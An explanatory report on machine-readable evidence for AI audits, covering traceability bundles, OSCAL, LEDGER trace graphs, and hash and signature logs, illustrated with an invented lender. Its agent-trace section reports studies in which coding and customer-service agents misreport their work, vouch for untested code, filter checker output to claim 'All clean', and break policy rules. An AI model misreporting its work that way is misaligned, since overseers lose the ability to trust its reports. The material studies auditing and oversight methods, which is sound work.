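| File identifier and type | Show which file this is and what kind of record it contains | EI-2603-001, fairness report |
| Location | Points to the file | runs/RUN-2603/artefacts/fairness.json |
| Hash | Exposes changes to the file | 9f2c…41ab |
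| Timestamp | Dates the file or its last check | 12 March 2026, 10:15 UTC |
| Producer | Identifies who or what made the file | Model validation team |
| Check identifier and result | Record each test against the acceptance criteria | CHK-RATIO-001: 0.867, pass |
| Status | Sums up the whole bundle | Complete, pass |

A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file's contents. If someone changes one digit in the report, the recalculated hash will almost certainly differ from the one in the bundle. But a person who can edit the evidence store can replace both the report and its hash. Goncalves and Correia leave the security of the store to each developer. A later section covers ways to prove that records are unaltered.

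The location field can also undermine the claim that bundles are portable. The preprint allows it to contain a pointer into a database, which is useless to an assessor who cannot log in to the lender's systems. The preprint's suggested folder layout avoids this by storing the files next to the bundle, so that copying one folder copies everything. The lender would still have to decide which files it can share outside the company. It can share a report with group totals, but probably not the loan applications behind it.

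The preprint's sample bundle lacks a bundle identifier, file type, producer and overall status, all of which are on the preprint's own list of minimum fields. Without the producer field, a lender who copied the sample would give the assessor no way to find out who ran the fairness test. The sample's only check appears from its name to be a hash check, which can confirm that a file is intact but not that its contents satisfy any requirement.

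Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, describes a similar bundle as the basis for a licence to operate an AI system. Software first checks that every required type of evidence is present. If any is missing, it calculates no score, and the application is refused or sent to a person for review. The whole bundle also has a hash, which would change if someone removed a damaging file. The lender could adopt the completeness check and the hash without adopting the licence.

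### A retraining makes the bundle stale

In September the lender retrains the model on newer loans (RUN-2609). The March report still describes the March model accurately, but it is not evidence about the retrained model, which the lender now wants to release. Goncalves and Correia would mark the March bundle as stale and keep it, so an assessor can still see what the lender knew in March.

The matrix can identify stale bundles because each control has a mapping rule, which lists the pipeline stages and files that the control depends on. The lender has six controls for its one requirement. The retraining changed the model and its training data, and three of the controls depend on these.

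| Control (all results invented) | March | September, before retesting | September, after retesting | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness test by sex | Pass, 0.867 | Stale | Fail, 0.754 | Pass, 0.883 |
| Fairness test by age | Pass, 0.86 | Stale | Pass, 0.85 | Pass, 0.81 |
| Fairness test by ethnicity | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Check that the training data cover all groups | Pass | Stale | Pass | Pass |
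| Staff review of refusals on request | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Monthly report on live approval rates | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete |

The September model approved 46% of women and 61% of men, so it failed the test for differences by sex. The gate blocked it, and the March model stayed in use. The lender then rebalanced its training data and retrained the model in October. This corrective action produced a new model, so the same three bundles became stale again.

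Some changes leave no trace in the pipeline. If a recession brings in a different kind of applicant, the model's approval rates can shift without any retraining, and no bundle becomes stale. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024), which used the AI Risk Ontology for an earlier form of machine-readable documentation, raised the question of which changes should trigger an update. Under the AI Act, "substantial modifications" do, but Golpayegani and colleagues found it unclear which modifications would count.

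An expiry date avoids some of this difficulty. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, requires applicants to have verified their evidence package within the previous seven days. For most classes of certification, an independent assessment must be less than three months old. If it is older, an assessor may update it by reviewing only what has changed, but after nine months the applicant needs a full reassessment. The lender could use both methods, marking a bundle as stale after any relevant run and after a fixed period.

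### Searching the matrix

An assessor with the lender's bundles can now run audit queries. Suppose the assessor runs them in late September, just after the failed test.

A coverage query for the model in use, which is still the March model, finds that two of the six controls lack complete, passing evidence. The lender has no evidence for the fairness test by ethnicity, and the monthly monitoring is incomplete because the February report is missing. Coverage is therefore 4 out of 6, or 67%. A missing monthly report lowers the percentage as much as a missing test for ethnic discrimination, so the assessor should read the list as well as the number.

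The assessor next asks which gates the March model passed, with which bundles and under which criteria. The search returns one gate and three bundles: the test by sex, the test by age and the check of the training data. The model could pass with two unmet controls because the lender had never connected those controls to the release gate.

The same query would expose a change in the criteria. If the lender had lowered its threshold to 0.75 in September, the ratio of 0.754 would have passed, but the assessor would see that the pass was based on a different version of the evidence specification and could ask who had changed it and when.

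The September refusal is useful evidence because it shows that the lender's gate has blocked at least one model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests testing a company's safety framework by looking for documented cases in which it stopped or altered a decision. If a gate has never blocked a release, passing results alone cannot show whether it works or is a formality.

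A change-impact query lists the controls that need retesting after a new run. In October it returns the same three as in September. The retests show that the age ratio has fallen from 0.85 to 0.81, so the correction for sex may have disadvantaged younger applicants. A lender that retested only the control that had failed would have missed this.

Lastly, the assessor searches for open faults. In late September there is one, NC-2609-001, for the failed test by sex, with a corrective action pending. An assessor who looked only at open faults would miss the largest gap in the lender's evidence, the lack of a test by ethnicity, because nobody ran that test and so there was no failure to record.

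Goncalves and Correia evaluated their design by applying questions of this kind to an illustrative pipeline, and concluded that the structure can represent what an audit needs. They left field measurements, such as how long an audit takes with and without the matrix, to future work. The claim that the matrix makes audits cheaper or better is plausible but untested.

The method also requires disciplined record-keeping. Staff must keep identifiers stable, give every file a version, and add new records without overwriting old ones. The authors accept that poorly governed organisations may struggle with this. Those organisations are often the ones that most need an audit, though an assessor could still learn something about them from a matrix full of gaps.

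### The assessor's findings

By November the October model is in use. The assessor records a finding for each control, using the bundle's own status only as a starting point.

| Control | What the assessor did (invented) | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness test by sex | Recalculated the ratio from the group totals; resubmitted 500 of the test applications through the query interface | Met | Fairly high |
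| Fairness test by age | Recalculated the ratio; noted that the test had only 1,000 applicants under 25 | Not established | Low |
| Fairness test by ethnicity | Confirmed that the lender holds no data on ethnicity | Not tested | None |
| Coverage of the training data | Read the lender's summary, without seeing the loan records | Nothing contradicts the claim | Limited |
| Staff review of refusals | Read 20 case notes and interviewed two reviewers | Met | Moderate |
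| Monthly monitoring report | Found eight of the nine reports since February | Not met | High |

The assessor disagrees with the bundle's pass result for age. The October model approved 472 of 1,000 applicants under 25 (47.2%) and 5,248 of 9,000 older ones (58.3%). The ratio is 0.81, which the lender's software counts as a pass. But with so few young applicants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.87, so the true ratio could easily be below 0.80. The evidence specification required a ratio but no margin of error. A better specification would set a minimum number of applicants per group or require the whole interval to lie above the threshold.

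To check the results for sex, the assessor picked 500 of the 10,000 test applications at random, and all 500 decisions from the query interface matched the lender's records. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, the mismatch rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that nobody invented the decisions in the report, provided the interface runs the live model.

It is much weaker evidence that the lender chose its test applications fairly. In September an analyst could have raised the ratio from 0.754 to 0.815 by deleting 300 refused women from the test data. The model would have approved 1,840 of the remaining 3,700 women, or 49.7%, against 61% of men. Every link in the matrix would have been in place, the hash would have matched the report, and the model would have passed the gate. Resubmitting applications would not have exposed the deletion, because the remaining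 decisions were real.

A complete matrix can therefore contain a misleading result, as Volkswagen's papers did. To discover that women are missing from the test data, the assessor would have to compare the data with the lender's full register of applications. The matrix helps by identifying the dataset, its version and the team that produced it, but the lender must agree to give the assessor access to the register.

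### Carrying the links in a standard format

Goncalves and Correia do not require a particular file format. If every lender invented its own, an assessor would need new software for each client. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, from April 2026, proposes using the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed with FedRAMP for computer security.

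OSCAL is a set of linked document types. NIST's *Layers and Models* describes them as a stack in which each layer refers to the layers below. A catalogue lists possible controls, and a profile selects the ones that apply to a particular kind of system. Higher in the stack, an assessment plan sets out the tests, the assessment results record what happened, and a plan of action tracks repairs to whatever failed. An assessor can start from a failed result and follow the references down to the control in the catalogue.

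Many AI controls need a measure and a numerical threshold, so the April paper adds 16 properties to OSCAL. Some define the test by specifying what to measure, the threshold, and whether a failure should stop the pipeline, raise a warning or only be logged. Others link the test to a risk, a treatment for that risk, an objective and a policy. Three more cover the reasons for the threshold, including its source and any consultation with the people affected.

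Existing OSCAL software ignores properties it does not recognise, so the additions will not break it. But a standard tool can also accept the lender's file as valid without reading the fairness threshold, so an assessor needs software that can process the new properties.

The paper illustrates the links with a gender fairness check that fails because the ratio is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.80. The failed check is linked to a treatment, reweighting the training data by group, and the treatment is linked to the risk it was meant to reduce, gender discrimination in credit approval. The risk is linked to the higher-level objective of making non-discriminatory credit decisions, and the objective is linked to the policy, the "four-fifths rule" from guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The assessor can then ask whether the lender ever applied the treatment and, if so, whether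 it found that the treatment did not work.

Tracing the check this far also shows that its threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, an American guideline about hiring, while the paper's example is a European credit-scoring system. The threshold may be reasonable, but the lender should have to justify it, and an assessor who saw only "0.65, fail" would not know to ask for that justification.

### Testing the system on credit data

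The system is an open-source software library. A compliance officer writes the controls in a policy file, and the developer adds two commands around the existing training code. While the model trains, seven probes collect evidence, including the functions the code calls, hashes of the data and the model, and a list of the installed software. The library then compares the results with the thresholds, using a collection of 104 measures. When a control fails, the library creates an entry for the risk and an open repair task. In blocking mode, it also halts the pipeline.

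They tried it on two types of system that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. The first was a simple credit-scoring model, trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. The policy file had five controls.

| Control | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of good and bad credit risks in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Gender ratio in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
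| Age ratio in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender gap in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The age check failed by a wide margin, which created a risk entry and a repair task as intended. The paper doesn't explain why the age threshold was 0.50 when the gender threshold was 0.80, although one of its new properties is meant to record such reasons. The policy also had no check of the trained model's decisions by age. The authors write that the age disparity persists because their correction addressed only gender, but the bundle doesn't include a measurement of that disparity in the finished model.

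The gender result is harder to interpret. Elsewhere the paper gives the underlying rates as 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. Dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.787, which fails the 0.80 threshold, whereas the reported ratio of 0.818 passes. The two rates average about 30%, the share of bad credit risks in the dataset, so they are probably the percentages of women and men labelled as bad risks. For good risks, the rates would be 64.84% and 72.32%, and the ratio would be 0.897. The same dataset can therefore pass or fail depending on which outcome the test counts. An assessor can discover this only if the bundle includes the group rates, and the evidence specification should state which outcome to use.

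To reduce the gender gap, the authors gave each training record a weight:

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Here g is the applicant's group and y is the label, good or bad risk. The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. The formula simplifies to P(y) divided by the rate of y within the group. If the rates above count bad risks, a woman labelled a bad risk gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.3516, or about 0.85, and a woman labelled a good risk gets 0.70 / 0.6484, or about 1.08. The model then learns slightly more from women labelled good risks and slightly less from the others.

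After this correction, the gap between women and men in the model's decisions was 1.2 percentage points, and the model's accuracy was 79.5%. The paper does not report the gap before the correction, so a reader cannot tell how much the weights changed it.

The second test used a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The same commands worked without changes to the model's code, and the library produced 37 results, divided by the patients' age and gender. The paper does not report how well the model performed. The test was meant to check whether the software could generate the files, and the output passed NIST's format check, which covers a file's structure but not whether its contents are true. No outside assessor took part in either test, and the first author founded the company that maintains the library. Because the code is open, others can repeat the credit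 test.

### Whether developers will use the format

The April paper supports its choice of OSCAL by stating that FedRAMP requires it for all cloud authorisations. But FedRAMP reported in January 2026 that it had processed more than 100 authorisations through its established route in 2025, and that no submission had used OSCAL. The OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) lists complaints that the organisation had collected from users. They found the format technically sound but too complex and very difficult to adopt, with too few tools and enough flexibility to create ambiguity.

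FedRAMP proposed to require machine-readable packages from September 2026, in OSCAL or another public format that at least five certified providers had agreed to use. Most of the comments expressed deep concern about the complexity. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) limited the full requirement on this route to services in the highest security class and moved the expected deadlines to May 2027 for new applicants and November 2027 for existing ones. Other services will provide some machine-readable data and the rest in simple text.

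The programme is also replacing the route. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), it will accept no new applications under the old rules after 11 June 2027. Every package under the new route, FedRAMP 20x, must include machine-readable data, and the rules include FedRAMP's own lightweight templates for it. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) reports that Germany's federal office for information security has published its basic security catalogue in OSCAL. Machine-readable evidence is therefore becoming more common in cloud security, but it may not use OSCAL.

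FedRAMP sees no need for a single format, since software can convert one structured format into another. That works when both formats define their fields the same way. If one lender's "gender ratio" compares approvals and another's compares refusals, the assessor still can't compare the two numbers, even if a converter copies both correctly.

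## LEDGER and the searchable record of an AI agent's work

Some of the evidence in a bundle may come from an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by running commands and editing files. If the lender had asked an agent to rebalance its training data in October, the agent might have taken thousands of actions and then summarized them in a few sentences ending with "all tests pass". The assessor would need to know which tests ran, on which version of the model, and what they covered. The answers may be in the session log, called a trace, but a trace lists events in chronological order and doesn't mark which ones matter for a particular claim.

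Agents' summaries often make claims that their traces don't support. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rate inside companies could differ.

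The tests cited in these reports are usually real. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, the agent had run the test suite before its final message in all 288 steps where the author's software could check. The study still confirmed 13 over-claims. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents later admitted were wrong. The agent had overstated what its work achieved in 69% of them and misreported the result of a check in only 6%. One agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check result was real, but it was for the previous version, which was still running.

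### From a log to a graph

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) proposes turning an agent's trace into a graph that a reviewer can follow backwards from a claim. The tracing software runs alongside the agent and doesn't require any change to it.

The software begins by capturing trace records. The prototype works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which notifies the tracer at fixed points, such as before and after each command. The tracer saves these notifications, copies the session transcript unchanged, and sorts its lines into messages, commands, results and errors. It also lists any lines it could not interpret, so a reviewer can see the gaps.

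The tracer then combines related records into evidence nodes. A command and its output become one node, and each file, table or plot that the agent used or made gets its own node. Higher-level workflow nodes group the evidence nodes into phases: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate and claim. Finally, the tracer connects the nodes with six types of edge, which are trace links in the sense used earlier. The examples below are illustrations based on one of the paper's sessions, an analysis of air-quality data.

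| Edge | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work | The user's request frames the cleaning plan |
| uses | A piece of work takes something as input | The script uses the sensor data file |
| produces | A piece of work creates or changes something | Running the script produces a table of hourly averages |
| informs | A finding shapes a later decision | A preview of the file informs the cleaning plan |
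| checked_by | A later step checks a change or result | The finished report is checked by a command that displays it |
| supports | Evidence justifies a claim | The hourly table supports the stated daily pattern |

### A claim with a path and a claim without one

In the air-quality session, the user asked the agent to clean a file of hourly sensor readings and find the hour at which each pollutant usually peaks. A reviewer who doubts the answer can start at the claim in the final report and follow a "supports" edge to the hourly table and plot, then trace those to the command that produced them. That command was the second run of the agent's script. The first run failed because the script needed software that was not installed, so the agent patched the script. The reviewer can also open the script to check how it treated missing readings, since a mistake there could distort the averages.

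The paper's other session can illustrate how a path breaks. The user asked for a new function in NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The agent's first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how the library's existing functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Suppose it had stopped after adding the safeguard and reported "all tests pass". The tests would have passed only on the code without the safeguard. Edges in LEDGER run forward in time, so no "checked_by" edge could lead from the safeguard to the earlier test, and the claim would have no path to a test of the final code.

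Agents do make claims like this. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. All nine reported success. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion, so an assessor with little time should start with the reports that claim success.

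The reviewer still has to notice that an edge is missing. Kim and colleagues leave the highlighting of unsupported claims to future work.

### An evaluation without a comparison

LEDGER's evaluation consists of these two sessions, both run with GPT-5.5. The authors chose the tasks, described what a good trace should contain, and examined the results in their own dashboard. They did not ask other people to review the same sessions from the plain log, time anyone's work, or plant false claims to see whether a reviewer would catch them. The case studies show that the software can build a graph a person can follow, but it is unknown whether the graph makes an auditor faster or more accurate.

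The underlying idea of checking each claim against the trace has better evidence. Yang and colleagues built a detector from a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and a list of typical errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The team that designed the detector also labelled the claims, so the detector and the labels may share some mistakes. But the detector needs no graph, so the case for LEDGER should require evidence that it helps an assessor more than a model that reads the log directly does.

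### Who draws the edges, and how often they are wrong

Ordinary software extracts the trace records, so the same transcript always produces the same records. A second AI model, the tracer agent, produces everything built on those records by deciding which ones belong together and which edges connect them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. The dashboard therefore keeps the original records one click away and also shows the tracer's own log. The paper gives no error rate for the edges.

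The nearest available figure comes from a different task. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, gave an AI agent 2,335 claims from fact-checking collections, each with a packet of evidence, and asked how the evidence related to the claim. The agent chose the right relation for 67.6% of them. It answered "supports" 770 times, and 165 of those answers (21%) were wrong. A false "supports" edge is more dangerous for an auditor than a missing edge, because it makes an unsupported claim look checked, while a missing edge only causes extra work. Many of the fact-checking claims were subtle statements about the climate, and a claim such as "the tests passed" may be easier to judge. But LEDGER's tracer also has to find the evidence in a long session before judging the claim.

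Some edges need less judgement than others. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) labels each edge as observed in the trace, declared through extra logging, or inferred from an assumption. An assessor could trust an observed "uses" edge more than an inferred "supports" edge. But even an observed edge shows only that two steps accessed the same file or record, and the later step may not have relied on the earlier one. Zhao tested whether such edges help predict which runs fail. On six collections of runs, they predicted failure no better than altered edges that kept each step's number of connections but changed what it connected to. The test is narrow, because an edge can be useful to a reviewer without predicting failure, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detailed graph is informative.

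An edge may also sway the person or model reading it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave AI judges the full trace and tools to inspect the results, then added a single cue about the verdict. On every dataset, the cue led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts. Nobody has tested whether a "supports" edge sways readers in the same way, but an assessor can guard against this by reading the evidence before the edge.

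### When the agent's own account enters the graph

LEDGER builds its graph from captured records, without asking the working agent to describe what it did. The graph still includes the agent's own statements, because its plans, updates and answers are messages in the transcript and become evidence nodes. If the tracer draws a "supports" edge from the message "I have verified the output" to the final claim, the graph treats the agent's own assertion as evidence for that claim.

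AI models are poor at discounting such statements. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that told customers a task was done when the database showed otherwise. Five AI judges did little better than chance at telling these failures from real successes. Advani examined three of the judges more closely and found that they gave higher completion scores to confident wording whether or not the task had succeeded. The judges were older models, and the GPT-6 Astra results suggest that newer ones do better.

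A simple safeguard is to require every path to end at something other than the agent's words, such as a command's output. The agent would still have influence, because it chooses the commands. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing "Checked", and reported "All clean". The remaining line showed that the checker had run on 236 files, and a later check found a formatting error. A path from the claim to the command would have existed, but a reviewer would have had to read the command closely to see the filter.

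An assessor can detect more harm by checking the final state of the environment as well as the agent's trace. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared two AI judges on 66 harmful runs in two test environments. A judge that read the trace caught 35 of the harms (53%). Adding the verdicts of a second judge, which saw only the resulting files and accounts, raised this to 62 (94%). In a third environment the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%, and the second judge raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the first judge. An assessor who receives only an exported trace can't make the second check, so the developer would have to preserve the final state as well.

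### What a record of observed runs leaves unsettled

Even a perfect graph describes only one session, but a developer usually wants to make a broader claim, such as that its agent follows company policy. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines what a collection of traces can establish about such claims, using 456 published runs in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled simulated telephone customers.

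The benchmark's scoring, which looks at outcomes, failed 231 runs. Huang added a checker for 20 policy rules, a check that what the agent had read supported its actions, and a monitor that predicts failure. Together with the benchmark's scoring, these methods flagged 407 runs. In one run that the benchmark had scored as a success, the agent restored a phone line after reading that its contract had ended. In another, the agent read twice that a customer had plenty of data left, told the customer so, and then sold an extra gigabyte for $2. The sale broke none of the 19 substantive rules (the other concerns formatting), and the agent had followed the rule to check usage first.

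Huang points out that the remaining 49 runs are not evidence of compliance, because each method detects only the failures it was designed for. The log also records what the database showed about a contract, and the database may have been wrong about whether the contract had ended.

Clean results support only limited conclusions about future runs. In 456 runs, four attempts at each of 114 tasks, the agent never broke the rule against making two tool calls in one message. Attempts at the same task tend to go the same way, so Huang applies the 3/n rule to the number of tasks, which puts the failure rate below about 2.6%. Counting every run would have given a bound of about 0.66%. The 2.6% bound applies only to customers whose requests resemble the 114 tasks.

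A result also applies to only one deployment, which Huang defines as a particular combination of model, prompt, policies, tools, permissions and environment. The rule against restoring lines with ended contracts applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. A software gate that refuses such requests would have blocked all 30. If every request passes through the gate, it guarantees that the agent cannot restore a line whose contract is recorded as ended. This guarantee covers only the agent with the gate, so a developer who sells the agent without it cannot use tests of the gated version as evidence for that product.

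### Full traces, redacted traces and summaries

An assessor who wants many traces has to ask for a lot of private material. The lender's agent might have opened thousands of loan files, and its trace could contain names, incomes and refused applications.

Removing identifiers from an agent's traces can make faults harder to diagnose, and may still leave people identifiable. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) created faults in synthetic business workflows, including cases where an agent returned the wrong customer's records. To diagnose this fault, an engineer needs to know that the records belong to someone else, but not who either customer is. A repair program produced the right output in all 210 faulty runs when it had full traces, but in only 140 after a standard tool had blanked out the identifiers. Even with the identifiers blanked out, a matching program could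 single out the customer in 225 of 240 runs, often from an encoded e-mail address that the tool had missed.

Replacing each customer's identifiers with a consistent pseudonym within each run worked much better. The repair program again succeeded in all 210 runs, and the matching program identified nobody. But an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify 97 of the 240 from the row counts alone. Another version of the export left out the counts and reported only whether the records matched the request. This stopped the attack without reducing the number of successful repairs. The pseudonyms covered exactly the kinds of identifier that the matching program looked for, so real traces could leak more.

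Traces can also reveal trade secrets. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) gave agents private instructions containing formulas, thresholds and working methods. Other agents that saw only the resulting traces gained 45–67% of the benefit of having the instructions. When an AI model rewrote the traces to hide the protected details, this benefit disappeared. The rewritten traces kept 91–97% of items such as final answers and tool names, but also 29% of the protected details. To detect copying, the method inserts harmless actions into some traces as a watermark. This should worry an auditor, because the record then includes steps that the agent never took. An assessor should ask for a version without the added steps.

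A summary exposes much less but can omit what the assessor is looking for. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the work of a simulated customer-support agent, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. In 200 cases the fault left the final reply unchanged. An AI judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged many of these runs, but it flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 and none of 100 correct runs. These runs were about six steps long, and a session with thousands of actions would be harder to check.

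The developer could instead supply summaries of every session and let the assessor choose sessions at random and read their full traces on the developer's premises. Hashes of the traces, recorded before the assessor chose, would reveal any later changes. If 60 randomly chosen summaries all matched their traces, the 3/n rule would put the share of mismatches below about 5%. If agents' summaries were as unreliable as those in Yang and colleagues' sample, checking ten sessions would give a 99% chance of finding at least one bad summary, provided the assessor recognised it.

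## Bundles checked offline and tests on a model that stays hidden

The hashes in the lender's bundles offer little protection while the lender can edit the store that holds them. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a stronger arrangement, designed for messages between AI agents that belong to different organisations. A reviewer can check a message long after it was sent without contacting any of the organisations, whose systems may by then have shut down or be controlled by one side in a dispute.

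The running example is a medical referral. A family doctor's agent refers a patient to a consultant, whose agent orders an MRI scan. The imaging provider's agent returns the result, and finally an agent submits a claim to the insurer. Each of the four messages gets its own evidence bundle.

### Signatures, logs and witnesses

The doctor's agent signs its message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that not a single character has changed since. But a signature doesn't stop the doctor's practice from signing a different version next month with an earlier date, or the recipient from deleting the message.

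An append-only log makes both harder to hide. The receiving organisation enters the message's hash in the log. The log's operator signs a checkpoint containing the time, the number of records so far and one hash that summarises them all. Anyone who keeps a copy of the checkpoint can detect later changes to the records it covers.

The operator could still keep two logs and show each reviewer the more convenient one. An outside witness can guard against this by also signing each checkpoint, but only after confirming that it extends the last one. The operator then cannot get the witness's signature on two conflicting histories.

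### Finding one record among a million

The summarising hash comes from a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. Suppose the lender's log has four loan decisions so far. The software hashes each decision to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes these in pairs to get ab and cd, and hashes that pair to get the root, which goes into the signed checkpoint.

To prove that the third decision is in the log, the lender gives the assessor the decision and two hashes, d and ab. The assessor makes three calculations:

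hash(third decision) = c

hash(c, d) = cd

hash(ab, cd) = root

If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, the decision was in the log when the operator signed. To alter the decision and still pass this check, a lender would need to find a different text with the same hash, which is infeasible with a modern hash function.

Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A million records is about 2²⁰, so a proof for one of them needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similarly short list of hashes can prove that a later checkpoint contains everything from an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

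The assessor sees only hashes of the other 999,999 decisions. Hashing doesn't fully protect short, predictable records, because someone could guess a record's contents, hash the guess and compare. Mixing a random value into each record before hashing prevents this.

### What the offline verifier checks

The reviewer runs the verifier on their own computer and gives it the bundle, which contains the message, the sender's signature, the Merkle proof and the signed checkpoint. The bundle may also contain the witness's signature, an earlier checkpoint with a proof that the log has only grown since, and evidence that the sender had authority to act for someone else. The reviewer also supplies the public keys, a copy of the log of witnessed checkpoints, and a policy profile that lists the checks a bundle must pass.

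Every profile requires the verifier to confirm that the mandatory fields are present, that the message matches its hash, that the sender's signature is valid and that the Merkle proof leads to the signed root. A profile can also require checks of the witness's signature, the checkpoint's place in the witnessed log, the log's growth and the sender's authority. For an insurance claim, the verifier also checks that the bundle contains the MRI result the claim depends on. If a required check fails, the verifier rejects the bundle and reports the first failure.

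An accepted bundle supports only the claims that the profile's checks cover. For example, a log entry does not show that the recipient took the message on for processing, so that claim needs a separate receipt signed by the recipient. In the prototype, the four additional checks are off by default, so a careless reviewer could report "accepted" after running only the basic ones. An assessor should therefore agree on the profile in advance and state it next to the result.

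### Genuine evidence in the wrong place

Alshammari and Bahsi generated 1,200 valid bundles from 300 synthetic referrals, and the verifier accepted them all. With every check on, verifying a claim took about 0.93 seconds on an ordinary PC processor, and the other messages took about 0.65 seconds each. Most bundles were between 4 and 7 kilobytes, and they shared a checkpoint log of 1.3 megabytes. Dropping the check against that log cut the time for a claim to 0.35 seconds.

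They also damaged valid bundles in 17 ways, such as altering a message, removing the witness's signature or attaching an authorisation that belonged to another message. The verifier rejected all 17.

Later tests found a weakness that these 17 cases had missed. The researchers took a valid insurance claim and replaced the MRI result behind it with another genuine result from the same patient case and examination. The verifier accepted the substitution in all 50 trials, and in 50 more that used an earlier result. It had confirmed that the result was authentic and of the right kind, but the claim's signed text didn't identify which result the sender had relied on. The researchers added a signed reference to the exact log entry, and the corrected verifier rejected all 200 wrong references.

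A lender's bundle could have the same weakness. The March fairness report is genuine, so its signature and Merkle proof would still be valid if someone attached it to the October release. The run identifier exposes the mismatch only if the lender included it in the signed contents of both the report and the release decision.

The prototype has no independent witness. Its witness key is separate from the log's key, but the same process uses both under the same administration, and the witness signs without checking whether earlier log entries have been changed or removed. The tests therefore show that the verifier can check a witness's signature, but not that two organisations would stop each other from cheating.

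### A simpler chain of hashes

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, July 2026) presents a lighter design, a small software library that records the steps behind an AI-assisted decision. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, so an edit breaks the chain at that point. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted and inserted records in 2,000 trials, and the software detected every change. Recording took about 22 microseconds per event, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to answer.

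To check a chain, the assessor has to recompute all of it, which requires the contents of every record. Recomputing took 1.2 seconds for 100,000 records, so time is not a serious obstacle. AuditWeave reduces how much the assessor sees by letting a record contain a document's hash instead of the document. A Merkle proof can show that one decision is in the log without revealing the others.

A more serious problem is that whoever controls the file can change a record and recompute every later hash, producing a valid chain. To prevent this, the lender would have to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company. Nakrani leaves this step to future work, although it is the most important part for an assessor who doubts the lender's honesty.

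### What a signature establishes

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) offers a way to state exactly what such mechanisms support. Each evidence claim has six parts: the event, the property claimed, the mechanism, the assumptions, the limitation and the threat it addresses. The model is conceptual, and Brömme does not test it on a working system.

For the validation team's signature on the lender's March report, the event is the signing, the property is that a particular key signed this exact text, and the mechanism is a digital signature. The assumption is that the key belongs to the team and that nobody else could use it. The threat is that someone later alters the report or denies having signed it. The limitation is that the signature does not show that the figures are correct, that the team was honest or that it had authority to approve the release.

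The same approach works for the lender's other evidence:

| Mechanism | What it supports | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The report is the one the lender originally hashed | The assessor has a trustworthy copy of the hash | Whether the report is true or complete |
| Hash published with an outside service | The hash existed by a certain date | The service is independent and available to check | When the lender wrote the report |
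| Recorded approval | Someone approved the release under a particular policy | The assessor can check the approver's identity and authority | Whether the approver understood the consequences |
| Entry in a log | The event passed through the logging software | The logger works and nobody can silently bypass it | Whether other events went unrecorded |

None of these mechanisms can correct a record that was false when the lender signed it. If an analyst deleted the records of refused women from the test data before the fairness test, as in the earlier example, the report would still get a valid signature, a valid Merkle proof and an honest witness's signature on the checkpoint. The assessor would need the full register of applications to find the deletion.

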